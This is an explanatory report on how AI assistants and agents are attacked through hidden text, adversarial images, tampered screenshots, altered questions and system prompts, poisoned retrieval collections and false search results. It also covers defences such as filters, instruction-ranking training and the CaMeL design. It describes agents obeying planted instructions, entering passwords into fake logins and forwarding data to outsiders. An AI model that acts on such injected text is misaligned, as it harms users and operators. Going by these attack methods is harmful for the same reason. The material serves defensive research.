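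The same researchers built an automatic check that compares the full-size image with nine smaller versions and rejects the image if new text appears consistently in the smaller versions. The check cut the attack's success rate from 61.4% to 24.3% and rejected none of 70 harmless images. Blurring or compressing the images made almost no difference.

### Small pixel changes that alter the output

In some attacks, the person and the model receive exactly the same pixels. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found that they could make a network misclassify a picture by adding a change that people could hardly see. The altered picture is called an adversarial example. If x is the list of pixel values in the original image and f(x) is the model's output, an attacker looks for a change d such that

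f(x + d) ≠ f(x), with |dᵢ| ≤ e for every pixel value i.

The bound e keeps each change to the image small. Researchers often use e = 16/255, which lets each colour value change by at most 16 on a scale from 0 to 255. In a targeted attack, the attacker also chooses the output they want the model to produce.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argued in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that such small changes work because networks behave in a largely linear way, so many tiny effects add up. Suppose that moving one colour value by the permitted amount changes the model's score for "dog" by 0.001. A 300 × 300 colour image has 270,000 values, so an attacker who moves every one in the direction that raises the score raises it by 270 in total. Random noise of the same strength would mostly cancel out, typically shifting the score by about 0.5. The attacker therefore has to compute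 the change, and ordinary camera noise seldom has the same effect.

The difference between what people and models see in an altered image arises inside the model, where an image encoder turns pixels into the numbers that the rest of the model uses. Attackers cannot inspect the encoders of commercial models, so they compute the alterations on freely available encoders and rely on them also working on the commercial models. Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *One Attack to Fool Them All*, tested this on ten commercial models, including GPT-5.4, Claude 4.6 and Gemini 3.1. They altered photographs to make the models describe a different picture that they had chosen. When each colour value in a pixel could change by at most 16/255 of its full range, the attack succeeded 77.1% of the time on average. On six of the models, halving this limit reduced the average success rate from 81.4% to 47.7%.

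A language model scored how closely the target model's description of the altered photograph matched its description of the chosen picture, and any score above 0.5 counted as success. The attack thus made models misdescribe the general content of a scene, for example by describing a market that was not there. Making a model misread one digit of an account number but read the rest of the invoice correctly is much harder, and the experiment does not show that anyone can do it. The bound limits only how much pixel values change, so people might still notice a change of 16 steps as faint texture on white paper.

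The consequences can still be serious. Nie and colleagues also asked models to screen images for violence, sexual content and other unsafe material. Their changes reduced the share of unsafe images detected from 76.3% to 9.1% for GPT-5.5 and from 65.7% to 1.0% for Claude Opus 4.8. More reasoning before answering did not reliably help. On GPT-5.5, the original attack's success rate rose from 64% with no reasoning to 70% with high reasoning effort.

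It is unclear whether newer models are more resistant. *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment* (2026) reports an attack success rate of 69.2% on Claude 4.6 and 76.5% on the newer Claude 4.7. But *On Success and Simplicity* (2026), which altered text and images together, found the small GPT-5 models more robust than the small GPT-4.1 models.

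If a clean copy of the image exists, subtracting its pixel values from those of the altered image reveals the change. Without a clean copy, a person can compare the picture with the model's description of it. Asking a second model is a weaker check, because one altered image can mislead several models in the same way.

### Five phone agents and their screenshots

Some agents operate a phone for the user by taking a screenshot, sending it to a model and carrying out the tap or typing that the model chooses. Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *(A)I Sees What You Don't*, tested five such open-source agents: AppAgent, AppAgentX, Mobile-Agent-v3, Open-AutoGLM and MobA. Each runs on a computer and controls an Android phone through a connection meant for software developers. The researchers assumed that the user had installed a malicious app that had no control over the operating system, the agent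 or the model. They ran each of seven attacks 20 times per agent.

| What the malicious app does | Result |
|---|---|
| Lays faint text over the screen | Six models read it in 18 to 20 of 20 trials at each opacity |
| Puts text behind the screen's rounded corners | All five agents read it |
| Covers a real app with a fake login page | All five agents entered the password in every trial |
| Alters the screenshot before the agent collects it | Worked in 19 or 20 of 20 trials on four agents; MobA was immune |
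| Listens to the internal messages that carry typed text | Worked in every trial on three agents |
| Reads typed text through Android's accessibility service | Worked in every trial on all five agents |
| Gets the agent to type text that the computer runs as a command | Worked in every trial on four agents |

The faint text had an opacity of 2% to 20%. The researchers put the limit of human detection at about 5%, based on earlier vision research, so a person might well see the stronger versions. The test phrase was "This is a line of text", and a trial succeeded if the model could read it. The near-perfect scores therefore measure whether the models could read the text, not whether they would have obeyed an instruction.

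The screenshot attack changes the image before it reaches the computer. Four of the agents save the screenshot in the phone's shared storage and then copy it to the computer with a second command. The gap lasted 50 to 500 milliseconds. In that time, an app with permission to use the shared storage can rewrite the file, so the model receives a picture of a screen that the phone never displayed. MobA sends the image to the computer without saving it on the phone, and Zhang and colleagues recommend this design as the most effective protection.

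One demonstration combined several attacks on AppAgent. The user asked the agent to send a message to a friend. A faint notice made the agent wait before taking its next screenshot, which gave the app more time to add an instruction to the file. The agent followed the instruction and typed text that the computer then ran as a command. The command only created a harmless file, but a real attacker could have taken over the computer the same way.

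All five agents are research projects, and commercial products may have defences that the study did not cover. Users who install apps only from stores that vet them carefully are also less exposed.

### Screenshots and uploads as evidence

Suppose the clerk's company complains to the supplier of its assistant and attaches a screenshot of the email. The screenshot records only the shapes on her screen, not tag characters or zero-width characters. Copying the text into another system may also remove them. Language Log's *Invisible text via Unicode tag characters* (2024), a post on a blog by linguists, notes that the publishing software WordPress appears to strip tag characters from the text it stores. Even a complete log can mislead someone who reads it on an ordinary screen. FireTail points out that a security analyst would see only a harmless emoji.

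The original file is better evidence than a screenshot, but it may still differ from what the model received. A service may shrink an uploaded photograph before the model processes it, and an investigator cannot reproduce the smaller version without knowing the size, method and software the service used at the time. With an adversarial example, the exact upload matters because a screenshot may rescale or compress the picture and lose the small changes meant to mislead the model.

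A phone's screen may be genuine even when the image file sent to the model has been altered. A copy saved on the computer after the transfer from the phone would contain the alteration, but some agents then draw numbered boxes on the image before sending it to the model, so that copy still differs slightly from what the model received. To establish what the model read, the operator has to keep the text and images as they were after the last processing step, along with the originals for comparison.

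## Questions, system prompts and source data changed before the model answers

An attacker who can change the clerk's question, the operator's system prompt or the records a tool returns does not need to hide an instruction in a document. The model then writes the false answer itself, so comparing the response it produced with the response delivered would not reveal the tampering.

The simplest change is to alter the question. If a clerk asked about invoice 4471 and a relay changed the number to 4417, the assistant would look up the wrong invoice and correctly report its account number. The clerk would then pay the wrong supplier even though the model had made no error.

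### Adding a sentence to the question

Fastowski, Prenkaj and colleagues (2025), in *Injecting Falsehoods*, studied a subtler change, in which an intermediary keeps the user's question and adds a sentence to it. Let q be the original question, χ(q) the altered one, and g(χ(q)) the model's answer to the altered one. A function Φ equals 1 if an answer is correct for a question and 0 if it is not. The attack succeeds if

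Φ(q, g(χ(q))) = 0.

The definition compares the answer with the question the user asked, not the one the model received, so the swapped invoice number would also count as a successful attack. Any wrong answer counts, even one the attacker didn't choose.

The researchers tested three kinds of added sentence and illustrated them with a question about who won the Nobel Prize for discovering that genes can change position on chromosomes. The correct answer is Barbara McClintock.

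- A *misleading instruction* after the question tells the model to answer wrongly. In the example, the model named Albert Einstein.
- A *false fact* before the question states that Marie Curie won the prize, and the model repeated her name.
- An *irrelevant fact* before the question concerns something else entirely.

The researchers made the false facts by having GPT-4o write a true sentence containing each answer, then replacing the answer with another of the same type. For instance, a sentence about Angola's independence from Portugal became one about its independence from Spain. The irrelevant facts were sentences made for other questions.

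The test used 1,000 questions from each of three standard collections, TriviaQA, HotpotQA and Natural Questions. Seven models had to answer without looking anything up. The researchers first asked the unaltered questions and kept only those that a model answered correctly, so that questions it already got wrong would not count as successful attacks. They then asked the model each altered question ten times, took the most common answer, and accepted it as correct if it contained the expected name or phrase.

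The table gives each model's average attack success rate over the three collections, calculated from the accuracy figures in the study.

| Model | Misleading instruction | False fact | Irrelevant fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 41.8% | 17.2% | 17.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 85.3% | 30.3% | 17.7% |
| Llama 3 8B | 52.5% | 23.7% | 33.6% |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 36.4% | 43.8% | 24.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 45.0% | 50.5% | 21.9% |
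| Llama 2 13B | 75.7% | 64.9% | 38.8% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 50.3% | 69.6% | 30.3% |
| Average | 55.3% | 42.9% | 26.3% |

Fastowski and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o-mini did so badly on the first attack because it is good at following instructions. Training a model to rank its instructions would not help much here, because the added sentence is part of the user's message and has the user's authority. It looks like a real request for a wrong answer, which a user might make when writing a multiple-choice quiz, for example. The first column therefore shows how readily a model follows an odd request, but is little evidence of how easily it can be misled about facts.

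The false facts are a better test of that. GPT-4o gave wrong answers about as often after an irrelevant sentence as after a false one, so the falsehood itself seems to have caused few extra errors. Some of the failures may be on questions that the model does not always answer correctly. But the smaller Phi-3.5-mini was much more likely to answer incorrectly after a false fact than after an irrelevant sentence.

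These questions were about facts the models had learned in training. The clerk's assistant learned nothing about invoice 4471 in training, so a false account number added to her question would conflict only with the records the assistant retrieves.

All seven models date from 2023 and 2024. *The Facade of Truth* (2026) includes newer ones and uses fabricated evidence instead of a single false sentence. Fabricated evidence also did harm in a test using 250 false claims, drawn from 16 existing datasets, that GPT-4.1 could recognise as false. In a case study, such evidence increased GPT-5's belief in a false claim and changed its advice, but the case study doesn't show how often this happens.

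An altered request can also go undetected when only the response is checked. According to Fastowski and colleagues, companies often use cryptographic signatures to verify that a response came from the real provider but leave the request unsigned. If someone altered the request, the provider would put a valid signature on the false response.

### Detecting the change from the model's uncertainty

The same researchers tried to detect attacks from the probabilities that a model assigns to its tokens. A confident model puts almost all the probability on one token, while an uncertain model spreads it over several. For an answer of T tokens, where pₜ is the probability of the token chosen at position t, one measure of uncertainty is perplexity:

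perplexity = exp(−(1/T) Σ log pₜ).

Perplexity is 1 if the model gave every chosen token a probability of 1, and 2 if it gave each a probability of one half. The researchers also used the average probability of the chosen tokens, and the entropy, which measures how widely the model spreads its probability over the ten most likely tokens at each position.

For each model, they then trained four classifiers on these three numbers to separate answers to altered questions from answers to clean ones. One classifier covered all three attacks, and each of the others covered a single attack. The reported AUC is the probability that a classifier gives a randomly chosen answer to an altered question a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen answer to a clean one. Guessing would give 50%. The average AUC was 94.8% for the misleading instruction, 86.7% for the false fact and 89% for the irrelevant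 fact.

The general classifier did worse than the three specialised ones, but it is the closest to what a company would need, because a company does not know in advance which attack to expect.

Fastowski and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who knows about the detector could choose an alteration that leaves the model confident. Some of their own false facts already had this effect. On TriviaQA, Phi-3.5-mini's average entropy was 0.21 without an attack, 0.60 after the misleading instruction and 0.19 after a false fact, so the false fact made the model slightly more certain. It was also the attack that misled this model most often.

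Another problem is that almost all questions would be clean in ordinary use, whereas the researchers added artificial examples to balance the attacked and clean answers in their data. Suppose a detector catches 90% of altered questions and wrongly flags 10% of clean ones. If half of all questions were altered, 90% of alarms would be correct. If one question in 1,000 were altered, 100,000 questions would produce 90 correct alarms and 9,990 false ones. Fewer than 1% of alarms would then be correct, and users would soon learn to ignore them.

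False alarms could be even more common in practice, because models are also uncertain about hard questions that nobody has altered. The detector also needs token probabilities, which not every service supplies. A relay that changed the question could change the probabilities too if they come back through it.

### The change to Grok's system prompt

A changed system prompt can affect every user of a service at once. Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, runs Grok, a chatbot that replies to posts on the social network X. According to an xAI statement reproduced by VentureBeat, somebody made "an unauthorized modification" to the response bot's prompt at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on May 14, 2025. The new text directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, which xAI said violated its internal policies and core values.

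Grok repeatedly raised false claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa, even in reply to unrelated questions. NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) reports that it also kept mentioning a chant once used in anti-apartheid protests. Around the same time, Grok questioned the accepted Holocaust death toll. The Decoder (2025) initially reported that xAI had not said whether the two were connected, but the company later blamed both on the same unauthorised change.

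xAI began publishing Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and said the public could review every change and comment on it. The company already had a review process for prompt changes, but the person who made this one had got around it, according to Neowin's *Criticism leads xAI to open source Grok system prompts* (2025). xAI did not say who was responsible. It promised measures to stop employees from editing the prompt without review, and a team that would watch around the clock for problems its automated systems missed.

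This was the second such case in three months. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* (2025) reports that in February Grok briefly suppressed sources saying that Musk and President Donald Trump spread misinformation. xAI co-founder Igor Babuschkin blamed an employee who had changed the prompt without approval.

The public account of the cause comes from xAI. If it is accurate, the attacker in both cases was an insider who needed no relay or hidden text. Users' questions could reach the model unchanged and still get a corrupted answer. People noticed the May change quickly because Grok's replies were public and often had nothing to do with the question. A change that affected only questions about one supplier's bank details would attract much less attention.

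Publishing a prompt lets outsiders object to its wording. It does not prove that the model received that wording when it gave a particular answer, because someone who secretly edits the live prompt may leave the published copy unchanged. An investigator would need a record of the prompt version used for each answer.

Even an honest review may not predict what a prompt will do, so reviewers may have to test the model after a change as well as read the new text. In July 2025, xAI removed another directive from Grok's prompt after the chatbot had started calling itself "MechaHitler". Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics and machine learning at George Washington University, told NPR that language models do not precisely understand their system prompts.

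### False results from tools and websites

An assistant can call the right tool with the right arguments and still get a false result. The clerk's assistant might look up the correct supplier in the accounts system and receive bank details that someone had altered. The model would then include the false details in a fluent answer.

In tests for *Attacks on Third-Party APIs of Large Language Models*, Zhao, Khazanchi and colleagues (2024) altered the data that weather, Wikipedia and news services returned to GPT-3.5 Turbo and Google's Gemini. They inserted false information, deleted important information, or replaced true values with false ones. The replacements were crude, such as changing the location in a weather report to Sydney or changing years to 1937.

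After a substitution, the models still repeated the false value in 89–96% of weather tests, 56–63% of Wikipedia tests and 58–76% of news tests. The study's headline success rates are the harmonic mean of this rate and the rate at which the true value disappeared. For GPT-3.5 Turbo with the news service, the false name appeared 75.8% of the time and the true one disappeared 95.3% of the time, which gives a headline rate of 84.4%. Someone who wanted a particular false account number in the answer would care about the 75.8%.

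Inserting false names beside the true ones in news stories succeeded only 8–12% of the time, while deletion succeeded 56–100% of the time across the three services. But a deletion counted as successful if the model neither noticed the gap nor made up for it, so these figures include answers that were incomplete rather than false.

Both models are now old, and some newer ones are more likely to flag possible tampering. *ClawTrap* (2026) describes a user asking an agent what is on the BBC's website. Before the page reaches the agent, an interceptor replaces it with a forged one that contains no instruction. With GPT-5-mini, the agent summarised the forged headlines as ordinary news. GPT-5.4 recognised that the page was not the normal BBC homepage, raised the possibility that something on the network had rewritten it, and suggested checking the BBC's news feed.

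This demonstration used one conspicuous forgery, so it does not give a success rate. GPT-5.4 could recognise that a famous homepage looked wrong, but it would have no similar way to detect a few changed digits in a supplier's account number, because the altered number looks as normal as the original.

### Poisoned document collections

Many assistants search a collection of documents before they answer, a method called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). A retriever converts the question and each document into lists of numbers, then scores each document by how similar its list is to the question's. It puts the highest-scoring documents into the context, and the model uses them to answer. In retrieval poisoning, an attacker plants a false document in the collection and waits for somebody to ask the relevant question.

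The false document has to pass two stages. The retriever must select it, and the model must then believe it over the other documents. The chance of success is therefore

P(success) = P(retrieved) × P(believed, given that it was retrieved).

If a retriever selects a planted document half the time, and the model gives the attacker's answer in 80% of those cases, the attack succeeds 40% of the time. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) describes PoisonedRAG, an attack that targets both stages with passages that are easy to retrieve and lead the model towards the attacker's answer. The survey also notes that poisoned material can persist across queries and sessions. One planted document may therefore mislead many users before anyone removes it.

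*ToxicRAG* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) allowed the attacker only one document for each target question. The document looks like an update to an established fact and contains no instruction. It acknowledges the old answer, invents events that overturned it, and attributes the new answer to supposed authorities. In the paper's example, the document cites newly catalogued studio contracts as evidence that Hugh Grant, not Greg Wise, played Mr Willoughby in the 1995 film *Sense and Sensibility*.

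The researchers tested four small open models on 100 questions from each of three collections. The attack success rate was 86–91% on Natural Questions, 74–80% on HotpotQA and 61–63% on MS-MARCO, a set of questions with web passages.

These rates probably overstate the danger to a large company archive. The full Natural Questions collection has about 2.7 million documents, but Lu and colleagues indexed at most 127 genuine ones in their main test. They indexed 200 for HotpotQA and 9,139 for MS-MARCO. A planted document competes with far fewer others in such a small collection, so the retriever is more likely to select it. The success rate was lowest on the largest of the three collections, although the questions also differed. The study assumed that the attacker can add documents, and it did not test defences.

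Poisoning can also make answers worse without misleading the model, by preventing the retriever from finding a useful document. *RAGStress* (2026), a benchmark for corrupted collections, measures damage as the drop in accuracy compared with a clean collection. It separately counts questions for which the retriever returns nothing, so that researchers do not mistake a failed search for a successful deception.

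### One false article at the top of the search results

In *Synthetic Web*, Shah and Ozgur (2026) measured how much harm one false source can do when the true evidence is still available. They used GPT-5 to generate four fictional worlds with a total of 15,476 articles on 77 websites. Because the people, organisations and events were invented, models could not answer from memory. They also asked GPT-5 each question four times without the articles and discarded any question it got right at least twice, which left 587 questions.

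Each agent could search the articles, read as many as it wanted within 100 rounds of tool use, then answer with a confidence score. In the adversarial version, the researchers put one plausible false article at the top of the first search. The genuine articles stayed in the index, and several independent ones supported each true claim. Every model answered every question ten times in each version, and Claude Opus 4.1 graded the answers.

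| Model | Correct with normal search results | Correct with one false article on top |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 65.1% | 18.2% |
| o3 | 48.4% | 16.7% |
| o1 | 39.0% | 8.4% |
| GPT-4o | 27.2% | 3.8% |

The number of questions GPT-5 answered correctly fell by almost three quarters. It barely searched more when the sources disagreed, averaging 6.61 tool calls instead of 6.45. The models also kept reporting high confidence as their accuracy fell, so a user could not have relied on the confidence score as a warning.

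Shah and Ozgur gave some of the same questions to people, who used the same search tool and did not know which version they had. The participants answered 98% correctly with normal results and 93% with the false article. The sample was small and came from one world, so it is mainly evidence that the questions could be answered.

The attacker in this experiment had a considerable advantage because the article was written for the topic and guaranteed first place in the results. The experiment did not test lower positions. The agents had only a simple prompt, whereas a commercial product might tell its model to confirm claims in several sources. OpenAI has released stronger models since GPT-5, and these results do not show how those models would perform.

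### Why filters for instructions miss false facts

One common defence scans retrieved material for instructions to the model and removes them. Such a filter is likely to miss a false fact, because a false fact need not contain an instruction. "Send the payment to this account" is a command, but "the supplier's account number is" followed by the wrong digits has the same form as the genuine record. A filter strict enough to remove every sentence of this kind would also remove the correct account details that users need.

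Zhang, Bertran and colleagues at Amazon measured the difference in *Beyond Instruction Override* (2026). They built 90 cases in which an agent does office work, maintains software or settles disputes between buyers and sellers. In one dispute, the order record allows a refund of $899.99, but the buyer's evidence contains text meant to raise it to $1,074.99. For each case, they wrote up to six kinds of injected text, all aimed at the same harmful result. They tested five models, with and without a filter that uses a language model to find and remove injected content.

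| What the planted text does | Example from the refund case | Success without filter | Success with filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives a goal | Refund the higher amount | 15.0% | 2.4% |
| Invents a rule | Policy adds repair costs to the refund | 21.2% | 5.4% |
| Predicts a consequence | A lower refund will cause a chargeback | 13.7% | 2.7% |
| Limits the options | The system cannot process a lower amount | 19.0% | 3.9% |
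| Reinterprets a figure | The displayed amount leaves out repairs | 12.4% | 9.5% |
| Misstates a fact | The authorised total is the higher amount | 18.6% | 12.1% |

With the filter, planted goals succeeded 84% less often, but misstated facts only 35% less often and reinterpreted figures 23% less often. A closer analysis of two models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GLM-5, found that the filter completely removed 78–85% of the planted goals but only 26–34% of the misstated facts and reinterpreted figures. Both models were also more likely to point out manipulation themselves when the text gave them a goal than when it misdescribed the situation. Testing the filter only on planted goals would therefore have made it look much more effective than it was.

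Even without a filter, these attacks failed in most cases, whereas the false article in *Synthetic Web* turned most of GPT-5's correct answers into wrong ones. One likely reason is that the user's request in the Amazon cases specified the disputed decision or named the record or procedure that settles it, while the agents in *Synthetic Web* had to work out which source to trust. The models and tasks also differed, so this comparison doesn't measure how much the more specific requests helped.

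Zhang and colleagues propose asking whether a source has the authority to settle the matter, instead of whether its text looks like an instruction. They call planted text an injection if it is meant to influence a decision that its source has no right to make, which is broader than the usual definition. If the clerk's company accepts bank details only from its own supplier records, for example, an email that states a new account number would fail the test, however innocent its wording.

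This test does not help if somebody has changed the supplier record, because the false number then comes from the source the company trusts. Zhang and colleagues call this misinformation, and say that detecting it ordinarily requires independent evidence. The clerk could check an old invoice that the company had paid without trouble, or call the supplier on a phone number she already had.

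## Defences against hostile inputs

People cannot verify every email an assistant reads, so companies use four main kinds of defence. They train the model to rank instructions by who gave them, screen outside text before the model reads it, design the software so that outside text cannot determine its actions, and restrict what the system can do if an attack succeeds. Most of this work targets false instructions, but false data is harder to stop.

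### Training the model to rank instructions

When two instructions in its context conflict, a model trained this way should follow the higher-ranked one. *IH-Benchmark* (2026) distinguishes this from ordinary instruction following, which concerns only whether the model carries out a given instruction.

OpenAI ranks its own system messages first, then those of the company that built the application, then the user's, and finally the results of tool calls. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, define the ranking with sets. Let B₀ be the set of all possible responses, and let Cᵢ be the responses that satisfy the instructions of role i, counting down from the highest. Then

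Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ if at least one response is in both sets, and Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ otherwise.

Suppose the operator allows only answers about supplier payments. If the clerk asks for a reply in French, the model can follow both instructions, so it should discuss payments in French. If a retrieved email contains an instruction to write a poem about the sea, following it would break the operator's rule, so the model should ignore the email.

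Read literally, this definition does not cover an email that tells the assistant to give a certain account number for invoice 4471. The email conflicts with nothing the operator or the clerk has said, so the model could follow it. To prevent this, the operator would have to add an instruction that account numbers may come only from the supplier records.

Guo and colleagues, who work at OpenAI, trained the small model GPT-5-Mini to follow the ranking. Each exercise contained a high-priority instruction that a short program could check, such as never revealing a PIN, and a blank space for a conflicting message of lower priority. An attacking model wrote this message, tested it on GPT-5-Mini, and revised it based on the result, within a fixed number of tries. GPT-5-Mini then earned a reward if its response obeyed the high-priority instruction.

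A model could earn many of these rewards by refusing whenever it sees the word "password". The researchers therefore added harmless requests that looked forbidden, such as a request for a password that the system message described as not confidential. They counted refusing these requests as a failure. When they left these requests out, the model's average score for answering harmless requests fell from 95.0% to 83.1%.

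Researchers paid 127 people to attack the original and trained models, with a bounty for success, and let them revise their attacks. The attackers succeeded on 36.2% of tasks against the original model and 11.7% against the trained one. The rate fell to 7.1% when a second copy of the trained model checked each response for violations. Attackers made an average of 52 attempts per task against the trained model, compared with 33 against the original.

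This test used the same types of task as the training exercises, which favours the trained model. On separate tests of prompt injection, the share of attacks it resisted rose from 44% to 100% on OpenAI's internal set, but only from 88% to 91% on a public one, CyberSecEval 2. Training left science and mathematics scores almost unchanged. However, the share of its answers that graders preferred to those of an older OpenAI model, o1, fell from 71% to 66%.

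The trained model also remained vulnerable to an attacker that adapts to it. When Guo and colleagues trained an attacking model against it, the attacker's success rate started low and gradually climbed. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) attributes such failures to the model internally giving too much weight to the lower-priority request.

Some developers use measures that need no training, such as putting tags around outside text or repeating the user's request after it. David C of the National Cyber Security Centre says marking outside text this way can make injection harder. The benefit depends on the model. Guo and colleagues found that repeating the higher-priority instruction helped the original GPT-5-Mini, but after they trained the model, such additions improved security little and sometimes reduced it.

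### Screening text before the model reads it

Before the model reads an email, web page or tool result, a classifier can estimate how likely it is to contain an attack. If the score passes a threshold, the software blocks the text, removes the suspicious part or sends the text to a person. In *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) counted 11 defences of this kind among the 41 published defences they reviewed. Some use a large language model to judge the text, which takes time and costs money, and others use smaller, faster models.

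Like the detector based on a model's uncertainty, even an accurate classifier produces mostly false alarms if attacks are rare. Suppose that one message in 10,000 contains an attack, and that a classifier catches 95% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of harmless messages. These figures are only an illustration. Among a million messages:

- 100 contain an attack, and the classifier flags 95 of them.
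- 999,900 are harmless, and the classifier flags 9,999 of them.

The share of alarms that are real is therefore

95 / (95 + 9,999) ≈ 0.94%.

Most alarms are false because harmless messages vastly outnumber attacks. Catching every attack would raise the share of alarms that are real only to 0.99%, whereas cutting false alarms to one in 10,000 harmless messages would raise it to 49%. On the public web, where Khodayari and colleagues found injected instructions on roughly one page in 100,000, only about one alarm in 1,000 would be real at the original false-alarm rate.

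A company that receives 10,000 messages a day would get about 100 false alarms and usually one real alarm. If the software blocked every flagged message, the company would lose about 100 genuine messages a day, including some invoices.

A second, slower check on the flagged messages would reduce false alarms. If it had the same error rates as the first and its errors were independent, 47% of the remaining alarms would be real, but the share of attacks that got through would rise from 5% to almost 10%. In practice, the two classifiers are likely to make mistakes on the same messages, so the gain would probably be smaller.

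Classifiers also miss attacks. David C warns against filters that look for known phrases, because an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) argues that screening usually fails against well-developed attacks, because recognising them is as hard as recognising a lie, and the classifier often lacks the necessary context.

OpenAI's example is an email that outside researchers reported in 2025. It looked like a routine follow-up about a company restructuring, with a list of tasks. In that list, it claimed that the reader's assistant had authority to look up an employee's details and submit them to a compliance system. The attack worked on ChatGPT in half of the tests with one particular user request. A classifier given only the email could not determine whether the company had such a system or had given the assistant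 that authority.

Companies can also look for signs of attack in the system's behaviour. David C points out that attackers will probably have to refine their method, so a series of failed tool calls may reveal an attack before it succeeds.

### CaMeL and separation by design

Attackers have often defeated published defences by adapting to them, and *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) notes that neither defensive prompts nor extra training offers a formal guarantee. CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025, provides a limited guarantee that outside text cannot add any action to the system's plan, even if that text misleads a model.

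CaMeL builds on a design that Simon Willison proposed in 2023, which uses two language models. The privileged model plans the task and never reads outside text. That job goes to the quarantined model, which cannot call tools. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, carries out the plan and passes information between the steps.

Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, give a short example in which an assistant finds Bob's email address in a chat channel and tells him about a meeting. In simplified form, the plan is:

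```
messages = read the channel "general"
address  = ask the quarantined model for Bob's address in messages
send "Meeting at 3pm" to address
```

1. The privileged model reads the user's request and the descriptions of the available tools. It writes all three lines before the system has opened the channel.
2. The interpreter runs the first line and stores the result under the name "messages". It attaches labels that record where the text came from and who may read it. The privileged model sees only the name.
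3. The quarantined model receives the messages and returns an email address. The interpreter labels the address as coming from the channel, because the model extracted it from there.
4. Before sending anything, the interpreter runs a security policy. This is a short program that examines the tool, the information going into it and the attached labels, then allows or refuses the call.

Suppose somebody posts an instruction in the channel to forward all its messages to an outsider. The quarantined model may try to follow it, but has no tool for sending anything. The privileged model never receives the instruction, and the plan contains no step that forwards messages, so the attack fails however persuasive the wording is.

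A false address for Bob is harder to stop, because the plan already includes sending a message to whatever address comes back. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) shows in a similar case that an address from an untrusted email stays labelled untrusted after the quarantined model has extracted it. A policy could use that label to refuse any untrusted recipient, but it would also refuse Bob's real address, which would come from the same channel. The company would need a less strict rule, such as accepting only addresses in its own directory or asking the user to confirm.

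The labels can also protect secrets. If the plan included sending Bob a summary of the channel, the summary's label would list the people allowed to read the channel. A policy could then block sending the summary to an address that did not belong to anyone on the list.

### What CaMeL costs

In the original results, as summarised in *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security*, CaMeL stopped nearly all attacks in the AgentDojo test environment, and task performance was comparable to that of an undefended agent. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, found a larger drop in performance. They compared agents with and without CaMeL on 112 tasks in which one agent delegates work to four specialists. CaMeL reduced the task completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, and by an average of 13.4 points for the two strongest, GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's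 Claude Fable 5.

Part of the difficulty is that the privileged model must write instructions for handling results it will never see, while an ordinary agent can look at a tool's output and adjust. Peters-Gill and colleagues had to add a description of the output format to every tool before CaMeL worked reasonably well.

They measured security separately, with a version of AgentDojo for groups of agents. CaMeL cut the average attack success rate from 12.9% to 0.2%. Most of that reduction came from two older models:

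| Model | Attack success without CaMeL | With CaMeL on each agent |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% |

GPT-5.5 resisted all 949 attacks without CaMeL, so this test could not show any benefit from adding it. Peters-Gill and colleagues caution that stronger attacks, adapted to the model, might still succeed. A company using a recent model would therefore lose measurable performance in return for protection against attacks outside the benchmark. The researchers also ran CaMeL without any security policies. Such policies would block more attacks but might also stop some legitimate tasks.

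The remaining successful attacks occurred when text passed from one agent to another. In a demonstration, a user asked a group of agents to send a colleague a summary of job applications. The database contained an instruction to email the information to an outsider. The agent that read the database and the agent in charge both treated this instruction as data. But the agent in charge then pasted the summary into its request to a third agent, which handled notifications. The third agent's privileged model treated the whole request as coming from its user and added the email to its plan.

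Peters-Gill and colleagues fixed this by giving agents separate channels for instructions and data. No attack in their test succeeded after the change, but performance on the 112 tasks fell by a further 3.2 percentage points on average.

Agents that operate a computer through its screen fit this design less well, because they normally decide each click after seeing the result of the last one. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the privileged model write a plan with branches for everything that might appear, such as a cookie notice or a login page. The plans averaged about 40 branches, compared with fewer than four for tasks in AgentDojo. On OSWorld, a test of everyday computer tasks, the system kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models.

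This design cannot handle some tasks. If the clerk asks the assistant to process a refund as the supplier's letter sets out, the privileged model cannot plan the steps without reading the letter. Wang and colleagues judged that 34 of the 41 defences they reviewed could not support such tasks without human help, because those defences accept instructions only from the user.

CaMeL can also waste work because it checks its policies only when the interpreter reaches the relevant tool call. Nikolaou and colleagues give the example of a security team that requires approval before anyone disconnects a computer from the network. If the plan lacks the approval step, the agent may complete a long investigation and then fail when it tries to disconnect the computer. Their extension checks the plan for such omissions before it runs and prompts the privileged model to correct them.

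### Limits on what the system can do

Companies can also reduce the damage from attacks that succeed. When the model proposes a tool call, the software checks it against the system's permissions, then carries it out, refuses it or asks a person. David C advises designers to consider the worst an attacker could do with direct access to the same tools.

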